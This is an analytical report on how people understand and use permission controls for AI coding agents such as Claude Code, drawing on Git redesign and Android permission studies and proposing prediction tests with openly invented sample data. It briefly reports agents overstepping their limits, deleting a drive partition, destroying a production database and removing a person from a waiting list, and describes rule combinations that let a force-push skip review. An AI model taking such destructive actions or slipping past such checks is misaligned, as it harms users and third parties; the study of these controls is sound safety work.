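The argument is strong for file edits. The programmer can judge the finished discount code by reading it and running the shop, whereas with a permission prompt she has to judge a step in isolation. Permission prompts also let a lot through, as Anthropic's test with planted commands showed. Cline takes a snapshot of the project's files after each command, so its checkpoints would restore the price list that Claude Code's rewind leaves deleted.

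Cline's proposal covers commands as well as edits, and a command can push code, send email or change a database. The snapshots contain only the project's files, so checkpoints don't reduce the harm from a mistake in any of these three actions.

Some actions also destroy the means of reversing them. Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy. In one, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition while clearing a single project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers can't add undo afterwards, because undo depends on what the action left intact.

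Backups may recover only part of the data an agent destroys. SecurityLab (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only some of the data.

In other cases, the harm falls on someone who has no access to the undo control. An agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list, then reported that it couldn't give the place back. Restoring the files on the user's computer would not have helped that person.

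Undo also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. A permission prompt appears before the action, while a checkpoint helps only if the user later realizes she needs it. In 152 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. An agent from the app builder Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Restoring the old code would fix the login check but wouldn't make those records private again.

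Undoing a change gets harder as later work builds up. If the programmer discovers the bad discount rule after a week, she and her colleagues will probably have changed the same files. She then has to choose between losing their work and separating it from the agent's by hand. For small mistakes, writing a correction may be easier than using the checkpoint.

Saving copies may also prevent fewer prompts than Cline's argument suggests. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval policies to 1,209 recorded agent runs without attacks. A policy that mainly separated reading from writing would have produced 1,895 prompts, and one based on their classes would have produced 1,904. Letting the agent add to private files without asking removed one prompt, if the software had saved a copy first. Most of these runs were customer service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies, in which agents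 rarely edit private files. A coding agent would probably benefit more, but an agent that handles email and bookings might benefit just as little.

None of this shows how well people use undo. Waghmare and Sufi ran no tests with users, and Cline gives no data on whether people who approve everything automatically find the mistakes at the end. Relying on undo makes sense only if people find those mistakes and know which changes the checkpoint will reverse.

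Replit's redesign combines undo with approval. The agent can no longer modify the production database and instead works on a development copy that can be rolled back. When the user publishes the app, Replit also applies the agent's structural changes to the production database, so a column deleted in development is deleted there too. The user can therefore let the agent experiment freely in development, but needs to check its structural changes before publishing, because a checkpoint rollback can't reverse them in production.

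## Controls that overlap or contradict each other

A user can understand each control on its own and still be surprised by how two of them interact. Suppose the programmer leaves the agent to work overnight in a disposable virtual machine. She chooses `bypassPermissions` so it won't stop to ask her anything, but the project's settings file still contains an "ask" rule for pushes. In the morning she finds the agent waiting for her to approve its first push, because Claude Code applies "ask" rules in that mode too. Both controls worked as Anthropic documents them, but the mode's name gave her no reason to expect a prompt.

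### Concepts and their purposes

The computer scientist Daniel Jackson's theory of software design helps explain such collisions. *Purposes, Concepts, Misfits, and a Redesign of Git* (2016), by Perez De Rosso and Jackson, applies it to Git, the version control software. In this theory, each concept has a purpose, which is the problem it solves, and an operational principle, a short scenario showing how it solves that problem. For example, the purpose of the trash on a Macintosh is to let people undo a deletion. Its operational principle is that a deleted file goes to a special folder, where the user can recover it until she empties the trash.

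A concept can follow its principle and still fail to meet the user's needs. For example, someone who deletes a file by mistake and forgets its name may have no easy way to find it in the trash. Perez De Rosso and Jackson call such a scenario a misfit.

The theory builds on Norman's account of mental models, according to Essence of Software, Jackson's website on concept design.

Perez De Rosso and Jackson use five criteria to look for the causes of misfits and find that Git violates all five. In Git, a commit is a saved set of changes and a branch is a separate line of work.

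| Criterion | What it requires | A violation in Git |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Each concept has at least one purpose | The stash, a store for unfinished changes, mainly works around problems with branches |
| Coherence | Each concept has at most one purpose | A commit both backs up work and groups related changes |
| Fulfillment | Each purpose has at least one concept | Git has no way to save an empty folder |
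| Non-division | Each purpose has at most one concept | "Ignored" and "assume unchanged" both keep a file out of commits |
| Decoupling | Concepts don't interfere with each other's purposes | Unfinished changes on one branch can stop the user from switching to another |

Commits, for example, cause trouble because they serve two purposes. A user who wants a backup should commit often, but keeping each commit to a complete set of related changes means waiting until they are all finished. A user who wants both has to give up one or tidy up her commits afterwards.

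### What the redesign of Git showed

Perez De Rosso and Jackson built a new version of Git called Gitless. It has no stash, because each branch keeps its own unfinished changes. It also has no staging area, where Git users collect changes before committing them. In Git, someone who edits a file after adding it to the staging area can commit the older version by mistake. Gitless addresses four of the seven misfits they describe.

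They tested Gitless on 11 people connected with computer science at MIT, who did six tasks with Git in one session and with Gitless in another. All of them had used Git before but had only a three-minute introduction to Gitless. In five of the six tasks, more people succeeded with Gitless. The largest gain was in a task where they had to leave a half-resolved conflict between two versions to fix something else. Ten people succeeded with Gitless and six with Git, and the difference in completion time was statistically significant.

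In the remaining task, ten people succeeded with Git and only seven with Gitless. With Gitless, the other four created a new branch but kept working on the old one. They had probably expected the command to also switch them to the new branch, as a similar Git command does.

Participants found Gitless less frustrating than Git, with average ratings of 2.91 and 4.73 on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of confusion barely differed, at 3.72 and 3.82, even though the redesign was meant to make the concepts clearer. Perez De Rosso and Jackson suggest that unfamiliarity with Gitless could explain this. That is plausible because participants had three minutes of instruction, but the study can't confirm it.

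Most of the tasks reproduced misfits that Gitless was built to remove, so the study is some evidence that the redesign eased those problems. As Perez De Rosso and Jackson acknowledge, it doesn't show that Gitless is better software overall. It also doesn't show that the criteria can be used to find problems in advance, because they had already collected the misfits from forums, colleagues and their own experience, and used the criteria to explain them.

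The misfits also trouble people outside the laboratory. Perez De Rosso and Jackson reviewed about 2,400 popular questions about Git on the programming forum Stack Overflow and found 41 that clearly matched a misfit. That is under 2%, but they left out doubtful cases, and 16 of the 41 questions had more than 100,000 views each.

This precedent supports using the criteria as a checklist for agent controls, but not as proof that a design is good or bad. The criteria also don't cover names, and the only conflict between some agent controls is in their names.

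### One word with two meanings

In Claude Code, "checkpoint" usually means a saved state that the user can rewind to. But Anthropic also uses the word for a pause, advising users who want a "human checkpoint" before a push to add an "ask" rule. If a colleague tells a programmer that there is a checkpoint before every push, meaning the pause, she may think of the saved state instead and approve a push believing that she can undo it.

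In Claude Code's settings, the value `default` selects Manual mode. The name made sense when sessions normally started in Manual, but interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode. A programmer who writes `"defaultMode": "default"` to restore the factory setting therefore gets Manual instead. The name is still accurate for scripts, which start in Manual if nobody sets a mode.

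Her mistake causes only some extra prompts. It is riskier to trust an old guide that says the default mode asks before every edit, and so leave the settings unchanged.

"Auto" has at least three meanings. Auto mode uses a reviewing model, "auto-accept edits" refers to `acceptEdits`, and the sandbox's "auto-allow" mode runs sandboxed commands without a prompt. A user can infer from the word that she will see fewer prompts, but not what protects her in their place.

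A "don't ask again" answer lasts longer for shell commands than for file edits. The unofficial guide reported this difference, and a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's documentation confirms it.

### Two words for one thing

Three of Claude Code's modes have different names depending on where the user meets them.

| Value in the settings | Terminal status bar | VS Code | Also appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
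| `default` | "manual mode on" | Manual | `manual` |
| `acceptEdits` | "accept edits on" | Edit automatically | "auto-accept edits", when approving a plan |
| `bypassPermissions` | "bypass permissions on" | Bypass permissions | `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, at launch |

The names also depend on the software version. According to the September copy of Anthropic's page, the command-line tool shows the label "Manual" only from version 2.1.200 onwards, so users of older versions won't find the name that current instructions use.

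The documentation for Qoder, another coding agent, lists five equivalent ways to start its bypass mode, including `--yolo` and `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The first sounds like a joke and the second like a warning, so two users could judge the risk of the same mode quite differently.

Different products also use different names for similar controls. Lecture slides from UT Austin divide these controls into those that determine what the agent can touch and those that determine when it must ask. The slides pair Codex's `approval_policy` with Claude Code's permission rules in the second group, but note that the match is imperfect because Claude Code's permissions also help determine what the agent can touch. A user who treats the two as equivalent will therefore misjudge one of the products.

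Reusing another product's name for a mode can help if the mode also behaves the same way. The coding agent CodeBuddy shares several mode names with Claude Code, and its *Permission Rules* explains that "deny" and "ask" rules still apply in `bypassPermissions` mode, as they do in Claude Code. Jackson's 2025 cheatsheet on Essence of Software lists needlessly inventing a new way to do something familiar as a design flaw.

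### One act with two effects

When the plan for the discount fix is ready, Claude Code normally offers two ways to approve it: "Yes, and use auto mode" and "Yes, manually approve edits". Each option both accepts the plan and sets the permission mode for the work that follows. The programmer may have read the plan carefully without thinking about how closely she wants to supervise the edits.

The labels include the second effect, so she can notice it. But if she was in `acceptEdits` before planning and auto mode is available, neither answer returns her to `acceptEdits`, so she has to accept another mode and then change it.

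An optional setting lets the user approve the plan and clear the planning conversation with a single answer. If the user typed a restriction such as "don't push" while planning, clearing the conversation would presumably remove it, as compaction can.

A refusal can also change the user's settings. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project in auto mode, she can answer "No, and block reads outside the working directories from now on". This refuses the read and changes her user settings so that the agent's file tools refuse such reads in every later session and every mode. To lift the block, she has to edit the settings and restart any running sessions. The phrase "from now on" indicates that the block lasts, but she could easily think it applies only to the web shop.

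### Hidden interactions between modes and rules

Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic notes that a more specific rule doesn't change this order. If the programmer denies `git push *` and allows `git push backup`, intending to make an exception for her backup server, pushes to that server still fail.

The outcome also depends on the mode. The table shows what happens to `git push origin main` in an interactive terminal session when one rule matches it and she uses no sandbox and no add-ons that make permission decisions.

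| Mode | "Allow" rule | "Ask" rule | "Deny" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Asks | Blocked |
| `dontAsk` | Runs | Refused without a question | Blocked |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs, with or without the rule | Asks | Blocked |

A user could not reliably predict three of these nine results from the names. An "ask" rule in `dontAsk` leads to a refusal, which neither name suggests, and the two names contradict each other. The name `bypassPermissions` suggests that the push will run regardless of the rules, but an "ask" rule still produces a prompt and a "deny" rule blocks the push. This count is a judgment about what the names imply, and users might do better or worse.

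The "allow" rule in `bypassPermissions` is misleading in another way. The push runs, as she would expect, but not because of the rule. If she deletes the rule to withdraw permission, the next push will still run.

An "allow" rule can also weaken auto mode. A rule allowing `git push *` does little for ordinary pushes to the project's own repository, which already run there without a prompt. But the rule also matches force-pushes, which the reviewing model blocks by default. In the documented order of checks, a matching "allow" rule normally approves an action before the model reviews it. A rule that a user wrote in Manual mode to avoid prompts could therefore let a force-push overwrite the server's history without review.

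According to Anthropic, a "deny" rule still blocks an action when a hook (a script that users can attach to check actions) returns "allow". However, add-ons called mods can approve some actions that a "deny" rule would block. The agent can also read a file either with its own reading tool or through a shell command, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other, according to a University of Vermont guide.

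The least visible interaction involves plan mode, which normally blocks edits. Launching an interactive terminal session with `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` adds `bypassPermissions` to the modes that Shift+Tab cycles through, and this alone lifts the block, even when `bypassPermissions` is off. In VS Code's chat panel the block stays, so plan mode can protect the discount code there but not in the terminal.

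### How to find and repair collisions

A designer can look for these problems in four steps.

1. List the controls, including launch options, settings, keyboard shortcuts, answers to prompts and typed restrictions that the software treats as binding. Launch options are easy to forget because users set them before the session begins.
2. State the purpose of each control in a short phrase and its principle in a short scenario. For plan mode, the purpose could be "nothing changes before I have read the plan". If the phrase needs an "and", the control may have two purposes.
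3. Mark the collisions. Look for shared names and shared purposes, and write down every effect of each act. Then change one control at a time and check whether the scenarios of the others still hold. Plan mode's scenario fails once `bypassPermissions` becomes available.
4. Merge, split or rename the controls, remove the dependence between them, or show the user their effective result.

The third step soon becomes too large to do by hand. Claude Code's six modes and three rule types make 18 combinations for a single command, not counting the sandbox or the launch options. But the software already has to work out the result whenever the agent requests an action, so it could generate most of the table.

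The next table applies the procedure to collisions in Claude Code. The fixes are suggestions, except for the name `manual`, which the command line already accepts.

| Collision | Repair | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| "Checkpoint" means both a pause and a saved state | Rename | The pause becomes an "approval pause" |
| `default` means Manual | Rename | Screens and guides use `manual`, and old settings files still work |
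| A typed "don't push" and a "deny" rule have the same purpose, but only the rule is reliable | Merge | Claude Code offers to save the typed restriction as a rule |
| Approving a plan also sets the mode | Split | The earlier mode returns unless the user changes it separately |
| Making `bypassPermissions` available lifts plan mode's block | Remove the dependence | Plan mode blocks edits in every session |
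| A mode and a rule together decide what happens | Show the effective result | "This push will ask you first because of your rule" |

Renaming a control is usually the easiest fix, but it doesn't change how the control behaves. If existing settings files keep the old name, the control also has two names, which is tolerable if screens and new instructions use only one of them. Anthropic should be technically able to remove the dependence in plan mode, since it already enforces the block in VS Code's chat panel.

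Showing users the combined effect of their controls would help most with modes and rules. Claude Code's `/permissions` dialog lists every rule and the file it comes from, while the status bar shows the mode, so the programmer has to work out the combined effect herself. A preview could let her enter a command and see whether it would run, prompt her or fail, and which control determined the result. Michael and Roesner report that Zhang and Wang's survey of web agents found a disconnect between the permissions users select and the broader ones that take effect. A preview would show users this gap before the agent acted.

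For many commands in auto mode, it could only show that a model will decide. It would also describe only the command she typed, but the agent could get the same result with a script that her rules don't match.

### Combinations worth keeping

Experienced users may object that they need the combinations that confuse others. Two participants in the Git study wanted to keep the staging area, and one of them relied heavily on it and on a tool for rewriting history. Some of these complaints were about features that Gitless lacked at the time, such as a way to commit only part of a file, which Perez De Rosso and Jackson later added. They also found that experts often defend a design once they have learned its oddities. But an expert's workflow can reveal a purpose that the designer missed.

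Simplifying agent controls can also remove protection. If `bypassPermissions` ignored every rule, its name would be more accurate, but a programmer working in a virtual machine could no longer let the agent do everything except push. Combining a permissive mode with a "deny" rule is useful, so it would be better to rename the mode or show users what their combined settings allow. The same applies to combining auto mode with an "ask" rule for pushes.

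Gitless could remove the stash because its branches serve the same purpose. Designers of agent controls could likewise remove a control only when another one serves its purpose. For example, Anthropic could hide `dontAsk` from people who never run scripts, but if it removed the mode, people who do run scripts would have no mode that refuses all unapproved actions, even those covered by an "ask" rule.

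Repairs can also confuse people who learned the old behaviour, as the Gitless command for creating a branch did. Suppose Claude Code started returning to the mode that was active before planning once the user approves a plan. A user in the habit of approving the plan and leaving could come back to find the agent waiting in Manual mode. If the earlier mode was `bypassPermissions`, the agent would instead run with almost no checks. The approval prompt should therefore name the mode that comes next, and tests of the repaired design should include experienced users as well as beginners.

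## Testing whether people understand the controls

Someone who reads the documentation closely can see that a name like `dontAsk` is misleading, but finding out how many users it misleads requires testing. Users rely on controls to predict what an agent will do, so the most direct test of understanding is to have them make those predictions. Other methods help to find problems earlier or to explain them.

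| Method | Needs users? | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive walkthrough | No | Whether a newcomer could plausibly find and recognise the right control |
| Heuristic evaluation | No | Whether the design breaks established principles |
| Product walkthrough | No | Whether each control does what its name suggests |
| Think-aloud session | Yes | How users reason while they choose a control |
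| Sorting and naming tasks | Yes | Which controls seem alike to users, and which names they expect |
| Prediction test | Yes | How many users know what will happen |

### Inspecting a design without users

In a cognitive walkthrough, evaluators go through a task and judge whether a particular kind of user would take each correct step. As Rieman, Franzke and Redmiles (1995) explain in *Usability Evaluation with the Cognitive Walkthrough*, the evaluators first describe the users and what those users know, choose a task, and list the actions that complete it. For each action, they then try to tell a believable story about why the user would choose it.

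DePaul University's *Cognitive Walkthrough* lists four questions for judging each story. The table applies them to a programmer using Claude Code for the first time. She wants the agent to edit freely but ask before each push. Her terminal session starts in auto mode, so the correct action is to press Shift+Tab twice, which selects `acceptEdits`.

| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Will she try to achieve the right effect? | Perhaps not. She may assume that the agent always asks before it publishes anything. |
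| Will she notice that the action is available? | She can see the current mode in the status bar, but not which mode the next key press will select. |
| Will she connect the action with the effect? | Only in part. "Accept edits" fits the first half of her aim and doesn't mention pushes. |
| Will she see that she is making progress? | "Accept edits on" confirms the mode, but not that a push will wait for her. |

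The most serious problem here is that she assumes the agent will ask. She therefore has no reason to look for a control, so a better menu wouldn't help her. The third question covers a different failure. Oregon State University's *Cognitive Walkthrough* points out that users can see a button without knowing it is the one they need.

A walkthrough covers only the correct actions, so the evaluators wouldn't consider what happens if the user presses the keys a third time and lands in plan mode. The method also concerns first-time use without training, which makes it a poor way to find errors that experienced users make out of habit after the order of modes changes. Evaluators complained about the amount of form-filling in early versions. According to Usability Body of Knowledge's *Cognitive Walkthrough*, Spencer cut the four questions to two in 2000 for teams with little time. Rieman and colleagues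 regard user testing as the most comprehensive technique, but it costs more and needs a working prototype.

Heuristic evaluation, which Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich introduced in 1990, is quicker. Several evaluators separately check an interface against a short list of general principles, such as keeping the system's state visible and using words consistently, and then combine their findings. They would probably object that Claude Code's phone view still shows the previous mode after a switch to `bypassPermissions`, and that "checkpoint" means both a pause and a saved state. But these objections are informed guesses about users, and some of the problems evaluators list may never affect anyone.

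A product walkthrough examines the finished software instead. The evaluator repeats the same task under each setting and records what happens, which is how Michael and Roesner found that "Needs approval" sometimes let a draft through without approval. Researchers should do this before testing users, so that they know the right answers.

### Listening to users and asking them to sort

In a think-aloud session, a participant says what she is thinking as she does a task, while the researcher mostly stays quiet. A log would record only that she pressed Shift+Tab twice. Her comments might show that she wanted plan mode and pressed the keys from habit, which is a slip, or that she chose `acceptEdits` because she believed it couldn't delete files, which is a mistake.

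A few sessions can uncover reasons like these, but not how common they are. Talking can also make people more careful than usual, and a researcher who asks "what do you think this mode does?" reveals that the mode matters.

Over six weeks, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues asked 157 Android users why they had allowed or denied permissions in daily life. The questions came immediately after each decision, when people could still remember their reasons, and no researcher was watching them decide. But the repeated questions may have made participants think about permissions more than they otherwise would have.

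Sorting tasks show which controls people expect to belong together. A researcher could write each mode's behaviour on a card, such as "refuses anything you haven't approved in advance", and ask participants to group the cards and name the groups. In a naming task, participants see only the product's name for a mode and describe what they expect it to do. If many of them describe `dontAsk` and `bypassPermissions` in the same way, the names need to be clearer. Both tasks measure what people expect before they use the modes, so they can't show whether people soon learn what an odd name means.

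### The Android study

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) remains a good model for testing comprehension, although it covers phones rather than agents. It examined whether Android users noticed and understood the permissions that apps requested. At the time, Android listed these permissions just before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel.

The researchers ran two studies so that they could check the results of each against the other. They recruited 308 Android users for an online survey through in-app advertisements. Each respondent saw three permission warnings, drawn at random from a set of 11, and ticked what each permission would let an app do. Each question had four options, plus "none of these" and "I don't know". Some of the wrong options tested fine distinctions, such as between reading a calendar and adding events to it.

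In the laboratory study, 25 people installed a coupon app on their own phones while thinking aloud. The researchers concealed their interest in security and didn't mention permissions until a participant did. After the participant passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

Few people in either study paid attention to permissions. In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, four of 24 people (17%) looked at them, and ten (42%) didn't know that the page listed any.

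Comprehension was even lower. Of the 302 respondents who answered all three questions, eight (2.6%) got all three right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. However, 53% of answers contained at least one right option, so many people understood part of a permission but misjudged its scope.

Felt and colleagues suspected that people had answered wrongly because they relied on the headings above the permissions, and recommended changing the headings. The permission to call phone numbers appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". About a third of respondents (35.3%) correctly answered that it would let an app make calls, but nearly as many (31.8%) thought it would let an app charge their credit card.

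In the laboratory study, after participants had described the permissions of an app on their own phone, the researchers also asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. One participant had asked what the text-message permission meant and correctly repeated the explanation, which would have been enough to pass a test of definitions. She still answered that her app, which had this permission, couldn't send messages.

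Many participants overestimated what their apps could do because they couldn't infer an app's limits from a missing permission. To know that an app can't send messages, a user has to know that sending them requires a separate permission. Even a participant with some Android development experience got this wrong. An agent's user faces the same difficulty when she sees a rule that allows running tests and has to work out whether it also affects pushing code.

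In *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*, Lake (2015) later announced that, starting with Android 6.0, apps could request permissions during use, which would make installation easier and give each request more context. Users could also withdraw a permission at any time in the settings.

With the new prompts, most people were still unsure what they were granting. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) tested 359 Android and iPhone users, and only 6.1% correctly identified everything covered by the permissions they were asked about. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.6% from 2012, because the questions and permissions differed.

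None of these percentages applies to agents, because a phone permission gives access to a fixed resource such as the camera, while the outcome of an agent's action can depend on a mode and several rules at once. Researchers can still copy the design by measuring attention separately from comprehension, asking participants for predictions as well as definitions, and recording their wrong answers.

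### A worked prediction test

A prediction test for Claude Code could use the six scenarios below. Each describes an interactive terminal session without a sandbox or add-ons. In every scenario the agent requests an action, and the participant says whether it will run, trigger a user prompt or be refused.

| Status bar | Rules and instructions | Requested action | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
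| "manual mode on" | None | Force-push | Prompts |
| "don't ask on" | None | Force-push | Refused |
| "bypass permissions on" | None | Force-push | Runs |
| "manual mode on" | The project's instruction file forbids pushes, but a rule allows them | Push | Runs |
| "bypass permissions on" | An "ask" rule covers pushes | Push | Prompts |
| "manual mode on" | A "deny" rule covers all pushes, and an "allow" rule covers pushes to the backup server | Push to the backup server | Refused |

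Each answer is correct twice, so someone who gives the same answer every time gets only a third right. The fourth scenario tests whether people can tell an instruction from an enforced rule. It has to state that the agent requests the push anyway, because participants might otherwise answer whether the model would obey the instruction.

Researchers should run every scenario in the version they are testing before they mark any answers. Felt and colleagues learned only after designing their quiz that Android apps could view and edit the photo library without any permission, so they had to change the correct answer for the camera permission.

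The following results are invented to show how to read such a test. Suppose 40 people take it and 26 correctly answer that `dontAsk` refuses the force-push. That is 65%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. A different 40 people would probably give a somewhat different result, so the researchers should also report a range. The Wilson interval is suitable for small samples:

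(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers (0.65), *n* is the number of participants (40), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 50% to 78%. People like these participants therefore do better than chance, but the test is too imprecise to show whether half or three quarters of them would answer correctly.

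### Which controls people confuse, and how sure they are

The 14 wrong answers matter as much as the score. The next table, also invented, compares all 40 participants' answers to the three force-push scenarios without rules. An asterisk marks each correct answer.

| Mode | Runs | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 2 | 36* | 2 |
| `dontAsk` | 12 | 2 | 26* |
| `bypassPermissions` | 29* | 1 | 10 |

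Of the 14 people who got `dontAsk` wrong, 12 answered "runs" and 2 answered "prompts". If they had been guessing evenly between the two, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Most of them seem to have shared a belief, and "runs" is the correct answer for `bypassPermissions`. The ten who expected `bypassPermissions` to refuse the push made the opposite error. Participants are therefore confusing the two modes, while nearly everyone understands Manual.

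If the action were an ordinary push, the answer "runs" could mean that people had mistaken `dontAsk` for auto mode, where an ordinary push would also run. Using a force-push makes that explanation less likely, because auto mode's reviewing model blocks force-pushes by default.

A wrong answer can come from ignorance or from false certainty. To separate them, the researchers can ask participants how likely they think their answer is to be right, from 33% for a pure guess to 100%. A group is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Suppose these were the results for `dontAsk`:

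| Stated confidence | Participants | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 29 | 90% | 20 (69%) |
| Less than 70% | 11 | 45% | 6 (55%) |

The confident people were right much less often than they expected. Nine of them were wrong, and they would have little reason to look the mode up before using it. Clearer help might reach the five people who were wrong and unsure, but the designers would have to change the name or the display to reach the other nine. Six of the 26 correct answers also came from people who were unsure and may have been lucky.

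An "I don't know" option is a simpler way to detect ignorance. In the survey by Felt and colleagues, a third of the people asked about internet access chose it. But it can't identify people who are confidently wrong, because they choose another answer.

Designers can then use the same test to evaluate a fix. Suppose they change "don't ask on" to "refuses unapproved actions", and 35 of 40 new participants answer correctly. The score has risen by 22.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 40. A sample of this size can therefore detect a large improvement but would miss most small ones. The participants should be new because the first group may have learned from taking the test.

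### Why ratings can't replace the test

Asking users whether they like the controls or feel that they understand them is easier than testing whether they do understand them. In one common questionnaire, the System Usability Scale, people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with ten statements about matters such as ease of use, complexity and confidence. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The questionnaire does not test whether users know what the system will do.

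A user who wrongly expects a prompt before every push could rate the controls highly until the agent pushes without one. Permission controls are especially prone to this problem because they often protect users by interrupting them, so removing prompts might well raise the rating even if it also removes the protection.

The confident survey answers that Salerno and colleagues collected and the high ratings of control in Yan's experiment suggest that self-ratings have the same weakness. People's reports that they looked at permissions are also a weak guide to whether they understood them. Felt and colleagues found that people who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation scored only 30.3% on average, compared with 18.6% for everyone else.

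Satisfaction is still worth measuring alongside comprehension. If a clearer label comes with so many extra prompts that people hate the product, they may turn the control off.

### Whom to test, and when to test again

Tests on experts can't replace tests on novices, or vice versa, because the two groups may make different mistakes. A novice may misread a name that an expert has learned, and an expert may rely on behaviour that an update has changed. Only 5.2% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues had used AI assistants for less than six months, while Yan excluded everyone who worked in the software industry. Researchers should report the two groups separately and include enough people in each for a precise estimate. With 13 correct answers from 20 people, the score is again 65%, but the interval widens to about 43% to 82%.

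Time spent with a product is a poor way to identify experts. Felt and colleagues found no correlation between how long people had owned an Android phone and how well they scored. Felt's and Shen's teams both kept security and privacy out of their recruitment advertisements to avoid attracting people with an unusual interest in those subjects.

A software update can make a user's correct belief about a permission wrong. In 2012, any Android app could see a user's existing photos, so users who thought an app with the camera permission could see them were right. By the time Shen and colleagues ran their test, a separate permission protected photos, but 37.3% of respondents answered that an app with the camera permission could see them.

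An old permission system can also remain in use alongside a new one. After Android 6.0, apps built for earlier versions still received all their permissions at installation. Shen and colleagues collected settings from 4,636 phones in 2018 and found at least one such app on 61.8% of them. The phones belonged to people who had installed a permission checker, so they may not be typical. When the researchers showed 180 Android users the installation notice for an older app, 38.3% wrongly expected the app to ask for permission again later.

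An agent's developers should therefore store the software version with each set of correct answers, run the scenarios again after every update that affects permissions, and retest existing users as well as new ones. The change in how Claude Code handles commands that delete the home folder would have warranted a retest.

Some questions have no fixed answer even within one version. The agent may choose different actions from one run to the next, but a test can handle this by stating the action, as the six scenarios do. A reviewing model's decisions can also vary. When Yan had a model label ten ambiguous tools ten times each, five received different action labels across the runs, while ten clear-cut tools received the same labels every time. Michael and Roesner warn that commercial agents may behave inconsistently where a model handles permissions.

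For auto mode, researchers could run a scenario 20 times to see how often the reviewing model blocks the action. Even if the model blocked it every time, the upper end of the Wilson interval for how often it lets such requests through would be about 16%, so "refused" would be too definite as the correct answer. A fairer question is whether the action could run without the user's approval. Someone who answers "yes, if the model allows it" understands auto mode better than someone who is certain the action would be refused.

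## Measuring whether people use the controls correctly

Researchers have to measure understanding and correct use separately. A programmer can answer every question in a prediction test correctly and still approve a push she should have refused, perhaps because she pressed Enter out of habit or read the command and missed the danger. Someone else may wrongly believe that `dontAsk` lets everything run, yet come to no harm because the software blocks the dangerous action.

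Comparing how well people predict a control's behaviour with how well they use it helps a designer choose a remedy. If people predict the behaviour correctly but still let unwanted actions through, a clearer name for the control won't help much. The cause is more likely to be the number, content or timing of the prompts.

### Five measures of correct use

| Measure | How to calculate it | Why it misleads on its own |
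|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | Overreach actions that didn't run, divided by all that the agent attempted | Refusing everything scores 100% |
| Required actions completed | Required actions that ran, divided by all that the task needed | Approving everything scores 100% |
| Number of prompts | Permission prompts the user had to answer | A product that never asks gets the best score |
| Total time | Time spent answering prompts, plus time spent setting up rules | Someone who clicks without reading is fastest |
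| Recovery after an error | Share of errors after which the user restored a correct state, and the time it took | Users who avoid most errors may leave only the hardest ones to recover from |

Yan used the first four measures in the experiment with a simulated assistant, and reported the first two side by side rather than as one score. An average would not have distinguished refusing everything from approving everything, because both average 50%. The second measure captures a drawback of the "never" rules in that experiment, which stopped 31 overreach actions but also 11 actions that the participants' own tasks required.

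Total time should include setup because setup can cancel out the time saved on prompts. Participants in Yan's study who set rules apparently spent about 31 of their 128.8 seconds setting them. Without that step, they would have been about 45 seconds faster on average than people who approved every action, instead of 13.

To measure recovery from an error, researchers should compare the final state with a correct copy, because a user can be wrong about what she has restored. They should also record when she noticed the error, which control she tried first and how much good work she lost. When an action can't be fully reversed, they can record whether she took the best remaining step, such as sending a correction.

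### Telling actions apart and leaning towards yes

A user can block more overreach by getting better at recognising it or just by refusing more often. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of the two.

Suppose each requested action gives the user an impression of how far it goes beyond her task, and she refuses when that impression passes some threshold. Actions that overreach give a stronger impression on average than actions within the task, but the two ranges of impressions overlap. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, *c*, is the position of her threshold, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

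Yan's participants who approved each action blocked 59.6% of overreach and completed 94.1% of required actions, so they refused 5.9% of the required ones. With *H* for the first share (0.596) and *F* for the last (0.059):

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 0.24 − (−1.56) ≈ 1.8

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½ × (0.24 − 1.56) ≈ 0.66

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A sensitivity of zero would mean that people refused both kinds of action equally often. The positive criterion means that they leaned towards allowing. With the same sensitivity and no lean, they would have blocked about 82% of overreach and completed the same share of required actions. They could evidently tell the two kinds of action apart better than the figure of 59.6% suggests, because that figure also reflects their lean towards allowing.

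This calculation treats 34 people as one person, so a few very cautious participants and many trusting ones could produce a moderate lean that nobody had. Pooling people with different thresholds also tends to make sensitivity look lower. Estimates for each person would be unreliable with only 18 decisions each, and for anyone who never refused a required action, *z*(*F*) is infinite unless the researcher applies a correction. The formula also assumes that both bell curves have the same width.

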